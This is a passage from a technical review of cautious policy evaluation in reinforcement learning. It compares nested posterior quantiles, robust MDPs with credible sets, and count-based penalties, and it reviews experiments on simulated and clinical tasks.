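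The loss grows with the length of the chain. Suppose a policy passes through 25 different states, and the uncertain transition vector in each adds an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ to the total value. Because independent errors partly cancel, the total has standard deviation √25 σ = 5σ, and its 5% quantile is 1.645 × 5σ, or about 8σ, below the mean. The nested calculation subtracts 1.645σ at each of the 25 steps, about 41σ in total, as if every error were unfavourable at once. The correction lowers the level at each step to 0.2%, which raises the penalty per step to 2.88σ and the total to about 72σ.

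| Estimate at the 5% level | Level per step | Penalty per step | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior quantile of the whole value | – | – | 8σ |
| Nested value | 5% | 1.645σ | 41σ |
| Corrected nested value | 0.2% | 2.88σ | 72σ |

Discounting limits the effect because later penalties count for less. If a process never returns to a state and faces an independent error of the same size at every step, the uncorrected nested penalty exceeds the whole-value penalty by a factor of √((1 + γ)/(1 − γ)), which is 6.2 at γ = 0.95 and 45 at γ = 0.999. If the process keeps returning to one uncertain state, as on the ward, it repeats the same error each time, so the errors don't cancel and the nested penalty is correct. The excess depends more on the number of separate uncertain vectors that matter to the policy than on the number of steps.

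An excessive penalty can also change which policy looks best. The recursion penalises a route through many moderately uncertain states more than one through a single very uncertain state, even when the whole-value quantile ranks them the other way. Lobo and colleagues show that the corrected nested value of their policy falls short of the best achievable posterior quantile by at most an amount proportional to 1/(1 − γ) times the widest gap, over all pairs, between a high and a low quantile of the one-step value. The bound is zero with one state, because the two quantiles coincide. It can be large with many states, but it shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of observations.

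### What happens as data accumulate

Song and colleagues work out how far the nested value of a fixed policy lies from the true value when there are many observations. They assume that the data come from one long run of the policy itself, and that each state keeps receiving a fixed share of the visits. Let n(s) be the number of visits to s, let σ(s) be the standard deviation of the next state's true value V(s′) when the process leaves s under the policy, and let z_α be the α-quantile of the standard normal distribution. Replacing the expected next-state value with its posterior α-quantile shifts it, on average over possible data sets, by

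z_α σ(s) / √n(s)

For α = 0.05, z_α is −1.645. The shift is large where there are few visits or where the possible next states differ widely in value. At α = 0.5 the shift is zero, so the nested median is neither cautious nor optimistic to this order of accuracy.

The full theorem follows the shifts through the whole process. Let N be the total number of observations, P the true transition matrix under the policy and V_nested the nested value. Then

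√N (I − γP)(V_nested − V)

approaches a normal distribution. Its entry for state s has mean γz_α σ(s)/√w(s) and standard deviation γσ(s)/√w(s), where w(s) is the share of visits that s receives. The entries for different states are independent. Changing α moves the mean and leaves the spread alone, since the spread comes from the luck of the data.

The proof combines two approximations. With many visits, the posterior of the expected next-state value is nearly normal around the value computed from the observed frequencies, so its α-quantile is that value plus z_α standard errors. The computed value varies around the true one with the same standard error. Song and colleagues then show that using the nested value instead of V inside the quantile changes the result only by a smaller-order term.

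Suppose the ward's true daily probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, as in the first example, so that V = 0.797. The next-state values are 1, 0.797 and 0, with a standard deviation of 0.294. With 100 observed patient-days, the one-step shift at the 5% level is −1.645 × 0.294/10 = −0.048, which discounting shrinks to −0.046. An ill patient spends an expected 1/(1 − 0.95 × 0.3) = 1.40 discounted days in the ill state, so the total shift is 1.40 × (−0.046) = −0.064. The nested 5% value therefore averages 0.733 across data sets, with a standard deviation of 0.039. With 400 patient-days, the shift and this standard deviation would both halve.

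Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, had proved the corresponding result for CVaR, under the stronger assumption of independent samples for each state-action pair. At the 5% level, the shift is 2.06 standard errors for CVaR and 1.645 for the quantile. Their 2023 paper gave a finite-data bound for both measures, which implies that the nested value converges to the true one but is too weak to use as an error bar. With 50 states and α = 0.05, the guaranteed probability that the bound holds is positive only once the policy's least-visited state has more than about 31,600 observations.

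Combined with the variance formula in the previous section, the asymptotic theorem shows when the uncorrected nested value is cautious enough. Let X(s,x) be the expected discounted number of visits to x starting from s. With many observations, the nested value and the posterior quantile value lie below roughly the same central estimate by different amounts:

nested: 1.645 γ Σₓ X(s,x) σ(x)/√n(x)

posterior quantile: 1.645 γ √(Σₓ X(s,x)² σ(x)²/n(x))

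A sum of non-negative terms is never smaller than the square root of the sum of their squares. So once the posterior is close to normal, the nested 5% value is at or below the posterior 5% quantile in every state without any correction. The two nearly agree if one state dominates, but if 100 states contribute equally, the nested penalty is ten times as large as the posterior quantile's. This argument does not apply to the checkpoints, because their posterior is far from normal, with all its weight on "always" and "never". Dirichlet posteriors with very small pseudo-counts and few observations have a similar shape, so the correction matters most where data are scarcest.

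### High quantiles and optimism

When α is above one half, z_α is positive and the recursion overrates poorly known actions. This is useful to a system that can experiment, because a low quantile can prevent it from learning something valuable. Song and colleagues give an example in which a safe action gives a reward of c at every step and reveals nothing, while a test gives no reward but reveals whether a risky option is good. Take c = 0.5, γ = 0.95 and a 90% posterior probability that the option is good. Always taking the safe action is worth 10. Testing and then acting on the result is worth 18.05 if the option is good and 9.5 if it is bad. But the nested 5% value with a fixed posterior gives the risky option a value of 0, even in the state reached only when the option is good. The system therefore chooses the safe action, which leaves the posterior unchanged, so it makes the same choice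 at every step.

*From Dirichlet to Rubin* (Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues, 2022) puts a posterior quantile inside the Bellman equation to avoid such traps. Its algorithm, Bayes-UCBVI, learns over T episodes of H steps each. The quantile level for each state-action pair is extremely close to 1 and moves closer as visits to the pair accumulate. The prior consists entirely of imaginary moves to an artificial state that gives a reward of 2 per step. No real reward exceeds 1, so an untried action looks better than any real one could be. As real visits accumulate, the posterior narrows and the estimate falls towards the true value.

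Tiapkin and colleagues prove that the total shortfall from the optimal policy is of order √(H³SAT), up to logarithmic factors, when T is large. No algorithm can do better in general, except in the logarithmic factors. The guarantee holds even if the prior is wrong, because the Dirichlet model is used only to compute upper bounds. Earlier algorithms add an explicit bonus for rarely tried actions and need complicated formulas to reach the same rate, whereas the quantile adjusts automatically to how much the next-state values vary. With B posterior draws per quantile, the running time is of order BHS²AT.

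The same optimism is harmful when no further data will arrive. Suppose a hospital has seen 80 successes in 100 uses of one treatment, has never tried a second, and starts with a uniform prior for both success rates. The 95% quantile is about 0.86 for the tested treatment and 0.95 for the untried one, so ranking by high quantiles puts the untried treatment first.

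## Comparison with worst-case evaluation over sets of transition models

In a robust MDP, the analyst specifies a set of plausible transition models and judges a policy by its lowest value over that set. The posterior affects the result only through the choice of the set. Unlike the posterior quantile, the lowest value obeys a Bellman equation, so robust MDPs are a common way to approximate the percentile criterion. But a set large enough to support a guarantee often gives a bound far below the quantile.

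### Separate choices at each state-action pair

Researchers often picture the minimum as the choice of an adversary who picks the worst model in the set for the policy at hand. The calculation is easy when the set is rectangular, which means that the analyst lists the allowed transition vectors for each state-action pair separately and allows every combination of them. The adversary can then choose at each pair without regard to the other pairs. If 𝒫(s,a) is the list for one pair, the robust Bellman equation is

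v(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) [r(s,a) + γ min over p in 𝒫(s,a) of Σₛ′ p(s′) v(s′)]

As in the nested recursion, taking the maximum over actions instead of the average gives the best policy.

In the hospital ward example, suppose the set contains every vector within an L1 distance of 0.2 of the posterior mean, which is 0.583 for recovery, 0.333 for continued illness and 0.083 for death. In the worst case, as much probability as possible moves from the best next state to the worst. A distance of 0.2 allows a shift of 0.1 from recovery to death. The equation becomes v = 0.95 × (0.483 + 0.333v), which gives v = 0.672, compared with 0.811 under the posterior mean model.

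The solution v is the policy's lowest value over the set. The worst vectors for all pairs together form a single model, which is in the set because the set is rectangular, and v is the policy's ordinary value under that model. Under any other model in the set, one Bellman step from v gives at least v in every state, so the policy's value is at least v.

If the set is not rectangular, the model that combines the worst case from each state may lie outside it. In the earlier example with states L and R, the starting state is worth X + Y, where X and Y are the two winning probabilities. If one must be 0.1 and the other 0.9, every model in the set gives a value of 1, but the robust Bellman equation uses 0.1 for both and gives 0.2. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Derman, Mann and colleagues, 2019) compares this approach to a chess player who prepares for the worst reply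 in every position, including positions that cannot occur in the same game. Solving the problem exactly over general sets is NP-hard.

Rectangular sets are a natural choice when the posteriors of the transition vectors are independent, because independence rules out no combination of vectors. But many vectors are much less likely to be bad at once than any one of them is to be bad, and worst-case evaluation over a rectangular set does not account for this.

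### Building a credible set from posterior samples

If the true model is in the set of transition models, the policy's true value is at least its lowest value over the set. So if the set holds at least 1 − δ of the posterior probability, that lowest value is a lower bound on the true value with posterior probability at least 1 − δ. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2010) does a version of this without a prior, building a confidence region from an observed history and finding the policy with the best worst-case value over that region.

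Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, build the Bayesian set as a ball around the posterior mean for each pair:

```
input: draws p[1], ..., p[n] from the posterior for (s,a); total error δ
centre = average of the draws
for i = 1, ..., n:
    d[i] = sum over s' of |p[i,s'] − centre[s']|
sort d[1], ..., d[n] from lowest to highest
output: centre, and radius = the value ranked ⌈(1 − δ/(SA)) n⌉
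```

The rule divides δ by SA because every ball must contain its true vector, much as the corrected nested recursion divides δ by S.

The earlier two-step chain shows how conservative this can be. The process must succeed twice, with independent success probabilities X and Y that are uniform between 0 and 1. The L1 distance between (X, 1 − X) and the centre (½, ½) is 2|X − ½|, which is also uniform between 0 and 1. For δ = 0.1, each ball must hold 95% of its posterior, so its radius is 0.95 and the lowest success probability in it is 0.025. The robust value is 0.025², or about 0.0006, compared with 0.0026 for the corrected nested value and 0.020 for the posterior 10% quantile. The true value is below the robust value with probability 0.5%, although the analyst allowed for 10%. Half of each ball's 5% error allowance covers success probabilities above 0.975, which cannot make the bound fail.

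Large problems also need very many draws. With the sepsis model's 18,800 pairs and δ = 0.05, each ball may miss only one draw in 376,000. Petrik and Russell used 1,000 draws per pair in their small test problems. With that many draws and more than 50 pairs, the rule returns the largest distance in the sample. In the sepsis model, the probability that all 18,800 balls contain their true vectors would then be about seven in a billion. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* calls this way of dividing the error impractical when there are many states and actions.

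Without a prior, concentration inequalities give a radius of

√((2/n) ln(SA·2^S/δ))

where n is the number of visits to the pair. With 50 states, five actions, 100 visits and δ = 0.05, the radius is 0.93, which lets the adversary move 46% of the probability. Petrik and Russell show that if the analyst knows the order of the states by value, S can replace 2^S in the formula. The radius then falls to 0.50.

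### Sets that fit the value function

A credible set is sufficient but not necessary for a quantile guarantee. In the example with a Dirichlet(10, 10, 1) posterior, suppose the set contains a single vector, which gives the bad state a probability of 7.7%. The value under this vector is 0.153, exactly the 20% quantile, so the set gives a valid 80% lower bound even though its posterior probability is zero.

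Petrik and Russell explain why requiring a credible set is stronger than necessary. If the set contains the true transition vector, the lowest expected next-state value over the set is a lower bound on the true expected value for every possible list of next-state values at once. The proof of the guarantee needs this bound only for the solution v of the robust Bellman equation, because v is fixed once the data are known. For a single state-action pair, the bound holds with posterior probability at least 1 − δ/(SA) exactly when the set contains a vector whose expected next-state value under v is at or below the δ/(SA)-quantile of that value's posterior distribution.

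The sets should depend on v, but v depends on the sets. Petrik and Russell's algorithm, RSVF, therefore starts with one guess for v. For each pair, it finds the smallest L1 ball that contains a low enough vector for each guess so far. It then solves the robust MDP, adds the solution to the list of guesses and repeats until the sets are valid for the latest solution. With one guess the ball is a single point, and it grows only when different guesses require different vectors. The algorithm may never stop, in which case the analyst can use the ordinary credible balls for the pairs whose sets are still invalid.

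*Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* keeps the credible set but changes its shape. The span of a state-action pair's set is the largest difference in expected value between two transition vectors in the set. The paper proves that the robust guarantee falls short of the best achievable posterior quantile by at most 1/(1 − γ) times the largest span over all pairs. A set can therefore be wide in directions that barely affect the value without loosening this bound much.

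To reduce the span, the paper weights each next state's error when computing the distance. For the L1 norm, the weight is proportional to |z − λ|^(1/3), where z is the reward plus the discounted value of that next state and λ is the median z. On the ward, z is about 1 for recovery, 0.81 for continued illness and 0 for death. An error in the death probability therefore counts 1.6 times as much as an error in the recovery probability, and an error in the probability of continued illness adds nothing. Transitions that the prior rules out get infinite weight. The procedure solves the posterior mean model to find z, computes the weights, and then recalculates the radius because the reshaped ball may contain too little posterior probability.

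Lobo and colleagues take this to its limit. They show that the quantile recursion of the previous section is itself a robust MDP, in which the set for each pair is

{p : Σₛ′ p(s′)v(s′) ≥ q_α(Σₛ′ p̃(s′)v(s′))}

Here p̃ is a random draw from the posterior, and for simplicity the reward depends only on s and a. The set is a half-space, defined so that the lowest expected value in it equals the quantile. It contains 1 − α of the posterior probability and excludes only the vectors that give v the lowest expected values, so it changes with v. The analyst never has to construct the set, because computing the quantile gives the same result.

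### How much wider a credible set has to be

With many observations, the posterior of a transition vector is approximately normal around its mean p̄, with a covariance matrix Σ. For any fixed list w of next-state values, the expected next-state value is then normal too, and its α-quantile is

p̄ᵀw − Φ⁻¹(1 − α) √(wᵀΣw)

where Φ⁻¹(1 − α) is the standard normal quantile, 1.645 for α = 0.05.

The ellipsoid of radius r contains the vectors p with (p − p̄)ᵀΣ⁻¹(p − p̄) ≤ r², where the inverse applies to changes that sum to zero because probabilities must sum to one. The lowest expected value over this ellipsoid is p̄ᵀw − r√(wᵀΣw). With r = Φ⁻¹(1 − α), this worst case equals the quantile for every w.

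To hold 1 − α of the posterior, the ellipsoid must be larger. Under the posterior, the squared distance on the left of the inequality has a chi-squared distribution with S − 1 degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of next states. The radius must therefore be √χ²(S−1, 1−α), the square root of that distribution's (1 − α)-quantile. The ratio of the two radii is

√χ²(S−1, 1−α) / Φ⁻¹(1 − α)

Lobo and colleagues prove that a credible set of any shape must extend at least this many times as far as the smaller ellipsoid in some direction. The ratio grows roughly with the square root of S. The last column uses the lower level required for a joint guarantee over S states.

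| Possible next states | Ratio at α = 0.05 | Ratio at α = 0.05/S |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.19 | 1.14 |
| 5 | 1.87 | 1.57 |
| 50 | 4.95 | 2.99 |
| 752 | 17.4 | 7.9 |

The smaller ellipsoid gives the correct 5% quantile for any w chosen in advance, even though it contains only 39% of the posterior probability with five next states and practically none with 50.

The ratio overstates the practical loss. It is smaller at the low levels that joint guarantees need, and S should count only the next states that are possible from the state-action pair, which may be few even in a large MDP. The theorem also concerns the worst direction, so the full ratio applies only when a set has to work for every w. If only v matters, a half-space is a credible set that extends no further than the quantile in the relevant direction.

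### What the wider set provides

That generality is sometimes worth a looser bound. Petrik and Russell prove that their credible balls give valid lower bounds for all policies at once with probability 1 − δ. The posterior quantile's guarantee can fail if a doctor favours a treatment because of cases missing from the record. With a credible set, every policy's bound is valid whenever the true model is in the set, so however the doctor chooses, the bound fails with probability at most δ. The set also remains valid if the hospital later changes the rewards or the discount factor.

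A second advantage is that the Bellman equation is exact. Its solution is the best achievable worst-case value, and one policy achieves it from every starting state. By contrast, the nested quantile value only approximates the posterior quantile value.

Sets can also protect against a wrong prior if their size doesn't depend on that prior. In the earlier example, where the bad state had a true probability of 1% and the prior had a small pseudo-count, the 20% posterior quantile was too high whenever the 20 observed moves included no bad outcome. For those data, the set of all rates that would produce no bad outcomes in 20 moves with a probability of at least 20% extends to 7.7% and gives a bound of 0.153, below the true value of 0.2375. If the data include bad outcomes, the set extends to higher rates and the bound is lower.

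A rectangular set can also cover probabilities that change over time. The one-step inequality holds for any vector in the set, so the robust value remains a lower bound even if the vector changes every day. On the ward, the bound of 0.672 holds even if the recovery rate depends on which team is on duty, as long as every team's vector is within 0.2 of the centre. A quantile computed for one fixed but unknown vector does not account for such changes. Derman and colleagues make the same objection to Petrik and Russell's method, which assumes a single fixed model.

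A credible set does not automatically provide the last two kinds of protection, because any errors in the posterior carry over to the set. In the earlier example with 50 states and a uniform prior, an action led to the same state ten times out of ten, and the posterior mean probability of that state was 0.18. If its true probability is 0.95, the true vector is 1.53 from the posterior mean in L1 distance. Posterior draws are on average 0.64 from the mean, so a ball around the mean that contains 95% of them excludes the true vector. If that state is the worst one, the robust value and the quantile are both too high.

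When the probabilities vary between the hospital's teams, pooling more of their records can make matters worse, because the credible ball shrinks around the average vector and leaves the worst teams outside it. The size of the set should then reflect how much the teams differ, which a posterior for a single vector does not measure. Derman and colleagues recentre their sets as observations arrive. They keep the radius fixed because re-optimising it each time would take too much computation, so the sets do not contain a stated share of the posterior probability.

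If the hospital trusts the prior, believes the transition probabilities are stable and wants to evaluate one policy, sampling whole transition models gives the quantile directly. Taking the worst case over a set would then only make the result more conservative. A set is useful when the hospital wants bounds for many policies or expects the ward to change.

### Subtracting a penalty based on counts

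Worst-case evaluation over an L1 ball of radius ψ amounts to subtracting a penalty. If the best next state has a probability of at least ψ/2, the worst case lowers the expected next-state value by ψ/2 times the gap between the best and worst next-state values. If the radius shrinks as visits increase, so does the penalty. *Achieving the Asymptotically Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses sets of this kind, centred on the observed frequencies. Other methods subtract a penalty directly, without defining a set.

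Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, analyse one of these, called VI-LCB (value iteration with lower confidence bounds). For rewards between 0 and 1, each step computes

Q(s,a) = max{r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P̂(s′|s,a)V(s′) − b(s,a), 0}

where P̂ contains the observed frequencies and V(s) is the highest Q in state s. The main part of the penalty b is

√(c · ln(N/((1 − γ)δ)) · Var(V) / n)

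where N is the total number of observations, n the number of visits to the pair, Var(V) the variance of V over the next state under P̂, and c a constant. Additional terms matter when n is small.

The proof that the result is a lower bound has two steps. First, with high probability, the penalty exceeds the error from using P̂ instead of P, so Q(s,a) is at most r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a)V(s′). Second, this inequality implies that the smallest difference between the policy's true value and the estimate, over all state-action pairs, is at least γ times itself, so it cannot be negative. The first step is the hard one because V and P̂ come from the same data. Chen and colleagues handle it with a leave-one-out argument, which compares V with a version that does not depend on the data for one pair.

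The guarantee concerns repeated data sets and needs no prior. Apart from a constant and a logarithm, the method finds a policy within ε of the best one once N reaches

S·C / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

where C measures how much more often the best policy visits a state-action pair than the data do. In large problems this can be far fewer observations than the S²A transition probabilities, so the method can find a good policy when nobody could estimate the whole model accurately. Chen and colleagues also prove that no method can do substantially better in general. If the best treatment never appears in the hospital's records, C is infinite. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, notes that reliable improvement is then impossible without further assumptions.

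The penalty in the proof is far too large to serve as an error bar. With 10,000 observations, γ = 0.95 and δ = 0.05, it must exceed an error bound of more than 11 standard errors, compared with 1.645 for the nested 5% quantile and 3.8 for its corrected version in the sepsis model. Chen and colleagues require only that c be large enough and give no value. An analyst who chooses a smaller c to get a useful number loses the guarantee.

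### Subtracting posterior standard deviations

*Bayesian Conservative Policy Optimization (BCPO)* (Chatterjee, 2026) applies the same idea to a posterior. BCPO defines the cautious value of a state-action pair as the posterior mean of Q minus β posterior standard deviations, and it also penalizes policies that differ greatly from the one that produced the data. With β = 1.645, the cautious value is the normal approximation to the 5% quantile. That approximation was too high on the ward.

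For finite problems, Chatterjee analyses a different calculation, which subtracts a penalty at every Bellman step. The transition part of the penalty is γ·b·max|V|, where

b = √(2 ln(2SA/δ) / φ₀)

and φ₀ is the total of the pair's prior pseudo-counts and observed counts. The proof treats b as a bound on the L1 distance between the true vector and the posterior mean, up to a constant that does not depend on S. But the proof's own argument brings in a factor of √S, and the constant hides it. With 752 states, 25 actions, a uniform prior and δ = 0.05, b is 0.19 for an untried action, while draws from the prior lie at an average distance of 0.74 from its mean. The final lower bound may still hold, since the error for any one V is usually much smaller than the L1 distance allows, but the proof does not establish it.

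The convergence argument also has a gap, because a step can multiply differences between value functions by up to γ(1 + b), not γ as the lemma states. At γ = 0.95, this factor is below 1 only if b is below 0.053. With 50 states, five actions and δ = 0.05, that requires about 6,650 observed transitions from every state-action pair. With fewer, the iteration can diverge. For example, in a single state with a negative reward after the penalty, V can fall without limit. Taking the actual minimum over a ball of radius b restores convergence, because the robust Bellman step always multiplies differences by at most γ.

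### Keeping the worst few of several models

*Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (Lin, Wang and Zheng, 2026) uses N sampled models instead of a set or a penalty. At each state-action pair, it computes the expected next-state value q under every model, keeps the k lowest values, and averages them with weights proportional to exp(−q/λ), so lower values count more.

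With k = 1, the method is a robust MDP in which the set for each state-action pair contains the N sampled vectors. With a very large λ, the weights are equal and the result is the CVaR at level k/N. For the ten draws from the ward's posterior, whose lowest values were 0.55, 0.66 and 0.72, keeping the lowest three gives 0.643 with equal weights and 0.595 with λ = 0.1. Lin, Wang and Zheng prove that the estimate never falls as k increases and, on average, never rises as N increases. The method is conservative, like other nested recursions, because the models with the lowest values can differ between state-action pairs.

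Their lower-bound theorem assumes that the true model is among the N sampled ones with high probability. Under a Dirichlet posterior, that probability is zero for any N. As with credible sets, the assumption is stronger than necessary, since the lowest sampled value only has to be below the true one. For a fixed list of next-state values and k = 1, the true expected value is below all N sampled ones with probability 1/(N + 1). A bound that holds at all 752 states of the sepsis model at once with 95% probability would therefore take about 14,700 draws per state.

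## Experiments on simulated, planning and clinical problems

The bounds in the previous sections do not show how much the methods differ on ordinary problems. Researchers have compared the methods mainly on small simulated tasks and have applied a few of them to relief supplies and intensive care. Most of these experiments rank policies. A different kind of test is needed to check whether a cautious estimate lies below the true value as often as it should.

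### Policies scored on models from the same posterior

Lobo and colleagues tested the nested quantile recursion on three tasks. In RiverSwim, a swimmer moves along a chain of five states towards the far end of a river. In the inventory task, a shop with 30 possible stock levels chooses among 30 order sizes. In the population task, a manager picks one of five pest-control measures in each of 50 states. They ran two versions of this task with different numbers of posterior samples.

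For each task, Lobo and colleagues simulated a data set, combined it with a Dirichlet prior, and drew separate collections of training and test models from the posterior. Each method computed a policy from the training models. They then calculated that policy's expected return under every test model and took the 5% quantile as the score. The score therefore estimates the policy's posterior quantile value and does not depend on the value the method reported. They repeated the training on ten random subsets, each containing 80% of the training models, and the ± figures are 95% confidence intervals.

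| Method | RiverSwim | Inventory | Population-Small | Population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested quantile | 68.5 ± 5.1 | 457.95 ± 0.74 | −3,102 ± 430 | −4,577 ± 147 |
| Nested quantile, normal formula | 67.3 ± 0.0 | 452.78 ± 0.02 | −4,006 ± 9 | −4,570 ± 39 |
| Worst case, unweighted L1 credible set | 67.3 ± 0.0 | 369.67 ± 0.00 | −5,615 ± 80 | −6,013 ± 1,178 |
| Worst case, weighted L1 credible set | 67.9 ± 3.8 | 454.10 ± 4.16 | −5,290 ± 1,084 | −5,408 ± 225 |
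| Worst case, set built without a prior | 51.5 ± 6.1 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | −8,648 ± 60 | −9,127 ± 141 |
| Soft-robust (best mean) | 61.8 ± 1.5 | 460.60 ± 0.00 | −3,647 ± 95 | −6,933 ± 154 |

Compared with the unweighted credible set, the nested quantile raised the inventory score by 24% and cut the loss on the larger population task by 24%. Weighting the set achieved 96% of this improvement on inventory but only 42% on population. The set built without a prior is so wide that its inventory policy scored exactly zero, the same as never ordering stock. The Bayesian methods scored nearly the same on RiverSwim, and two of them scored exactly 67.27, which suggests that they found the same policy.

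The soft-robust method, which Lobo and colleagues describe as maximising the mean return, scored slightly higher than the nested quantile on the inventory problem, and its advantage grew as the level rose. Each pair in the next table lists the nested quantile's score first, then the soft-robust method's.

| Level of the score | RiverSwim | Inventory | Population-Small | Population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
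| 5% | 69 / 62 | 458 / 461 | −3,102 / −3,647 | −4,577 / −6,933 |
| 15% | 84 / 115 | 475 / 478 | −1,878 / −2,053 | −3,338 / −3,869 |
| 30% | 100 / 165 | 483 / 485 | −1,118 / −692 | −1,850 / −1,565 |

At the 30% level, the policy with the best mean beat the nested quantile on all four tasks, even though the nested recursion is designed to maximise that quantile. Lobo and colleagues suggest that maximising the mean works better when a task needs little robustness. The excess penalty of the nested recursion probably contributes. The swimmer has to pass through several uncertain states to reach the far end of the river, and the recursion treats each one as unfavourable. On the inventory task, the 5% and 30% scores are within about 5% of each other, so the posterior is narrow and a cautious policy can gain little.

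The confidence intervals reflect only the random choice of which 80% of the models to use. Two such subsets share about 80% of their models, and the data set and test models stay the same across repetitions. The intervals may therefore understate how much the ranking would change with a second data set from the same task.

The samples are also too small to test the theorem behind the method. For a joint 95% guarantee over the 30 inventory states, the recursion needs a level of 0.05/30, or 0.17%, at each state. Each training set for this task had 80 models, so the best available estimate of that quantile is the lowest of the 80 draws, which lies above the true quantile with probability 87%.

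The most important limit is that the training and test models come from the same posterior, so the test models share any error in it. If the posterior is right, the scores correctly show which policy has the best quantile. But a policy that exploited the uniform prior's mistake in the earlier 50-state example would score just as well on the test models as on the training models. Lobo and colleagues found similar trends on the training and test models, which shows that 80 draws represented the posterior well enough for this purpose but provides no evidence that the posterior describes the river or the pests accurately.

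### Guaranteed returns

*Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs*, on which Lobo and colleagues built, instead measured the return that a robust MDP guarantees, using five tasks. The loss is the best return under the posterior mean model (the forecast return) minus the guaranteed return, divided by the absolute value of the forecast return. A loss of 0 would mean that the guaranteed return equals the forecast, which may be unachievable. When the forecast is positive, a loss of 1 means a guaranteed return of zero. All the figures are for L1 sets and a 95% guarantee.

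| Task | Credible set, unweighted | Credible set, weighted | Set without a prior, unweighted | Set without a prior, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim (6 states) | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Machine replacement (10 states) | 1.56 | 0.41 | 5.83 | 1.05 |
| Population growth | 5.24 | 1.84 | 5.66 | 5.55 |
| Inventory | 0.97 | 0.90 | 1.05 | 0.99 |
| Cart-pole (200 states) | 0.77 | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

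Weighting cut the Bayesian loss by a factor of 2.8 on average (geometric mean) and the loss without a prior by a factor of 1.6. Almost all of the improvement without a prior came from the two smallest tasks. On the other three, weighting the sets reduced that loss by 6% or less.

A worst-case calculation can pick a good policy while greatly understating its value, so guarantees and policies need separate measurements. In the inventory row, even the weighted credible set guarantees only 10% of the forecast return. But on Lobo and colleagues' inventory task, which has a different purchase price, the policy from a weighted credible set scored 454, against 458 for the nested quantile. As with the nested recursion, the analyst can report the policy's sampled posterior quantile instead of the guarantee.

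### A test of coverage

Testing whether the quantile covers the truth requires a known true model and many data sets:

1. Fix a true transition model and compute the policy's true value by solving the ordinary linear equations.
2. Simulate a data set of the chosen size from that model, form the posterior, and compute the 5% quantile of the value.
3. Record whether the quantile exceeds the true value, and by how much.
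4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, then change the true model or the size of the data set.

If the method has its intended coverage, the quantile exceeds the true value in about 5% of the data sets. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* states the condition more generally, with one rule that chooses a policy from the data and another that computes an estimate from the data. The true return of the chosen policy must be at least the estimate with probability 1 − δ over data sets. If the analyst will choose the policy from the data, the test should repeat that choice for every data set, because choosing the best-looking of several options can make the quantile exceed the true value in far more than 5% of data sets.

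A useful first test is to draw the true models from the prior. The miss rate must then be 5% for any amount of data, apart from sampling error, so any other rate indicates a mistake in the code. Later runs should use a single fixed true model, because an applied problem has only one.

In a very small problem, the miss rates can be calculated from the binomial distribution without simulation. Suppose a treatment either succeeds or fails, its value is its success rate, the prior is uniform, and each data set contains 20 patients.

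| True success rate | Data sets in which the 5% quantile is too high |
|---|---|
| 0.002 | 100% |
| 0.017 | 29% |
| 0.02 | 6.0% |
| 0.1 | 4.3% |
| 0.5 | 5.8% |
| 0.7 | 3.5% |
| 0.9 | 0% |

The miss rate at a single true rate can be anything from 0% to 100%. A miss is impossible at a true rate of 0.9, since even 20 successes in 20 trials give a 5% quantile of only 0.867, and certain at 0.002, since even 20 failures give 0.0024. The test should also record the size of the error, because some misses are harmless. At a true rate of 0.017, for example, most misses come from data sets with exactly one success, for which the quantile is 0.0172, only 0.0002 too high.

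If the true miss rate is 5%, the test estimates it with a standard error of about one percentage point from 500 data sets and 0.2 points from 10,000. With 1,000 posterior draws for each of 500 data sets, the analyst has to solve half a million linear systems, which takes minutes for 50 states.

One experiment in Wang and Zhou's 2025 paper has nearly this design. They used Frozen Lake, a four-by-four grid in which a player tries to cross slippery ice to a goal without falling into any of four holes. They fixed the true model, simulated data by running its optimal policy, and computed the nested CVaR value from 5,000 posterior draws. They repeated this 500 times for each of four data sizes, from 10,000 to 1 million observations. For one state, they plotted the distribution of the error against the normal distribution in their theorem, and the match improved with more data.

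This confirms the formula for large data sets. For the nested 5% quantile, the corresponding theorem of Song and colleagues implies a miss rate of 5% if all the uncertainty comes from one state, 1% with two equally important states, and 0.05% with four. So with plentiful data, the nested value is too high less often than intended. But even the smallest of Wang and Zhou's data sets averaged 625 observations per state, so the experiment does not test the hard cases for coverage, which have five or ten observations and a rare bad outcome.

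### Caution while learning

In Wang and Zhou's main experiments, the system keeps collecting data, so a cautious policy affects both learning and reward. They measured regret, the total shortfall in value compared with always using the optimal policy. The usual alternative is posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling, which draws one model from the posterior and follows the optimal policy for that model until the next draw.

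Wang and Zhou's algorithm draws several models every ten steps and applies a nested CVaR to them. The number of draws is one divided by the CVaR level, so the CVaR at each state-action pair is the lowest value among the draws, such as the lowest of ten at the 0.1 level. Wang and Zhou ran the algorithm 500 times on Frozen Lake with levels of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.01, and varied the chance that an attempt to leave a hole succeeds.

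| Chance of leaving a hole per attempt | Value of being in a hole, relative to the square beyond it | Level with the lowest regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29% | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 44% | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | 71% | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 76% | 0.2 |

The discount factor of 0.8 explains the middle column. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a hole is worth 0.8p/(1 − 0.8(1 − p)) times the value of the square beyond it, while a certain step to that square is worth 80% of its value. The player therefore loses almost no value by falling into a hole that can usually be left at once, and learns just as much. When the player stays stuck for ten attempts on average, more caution is better.

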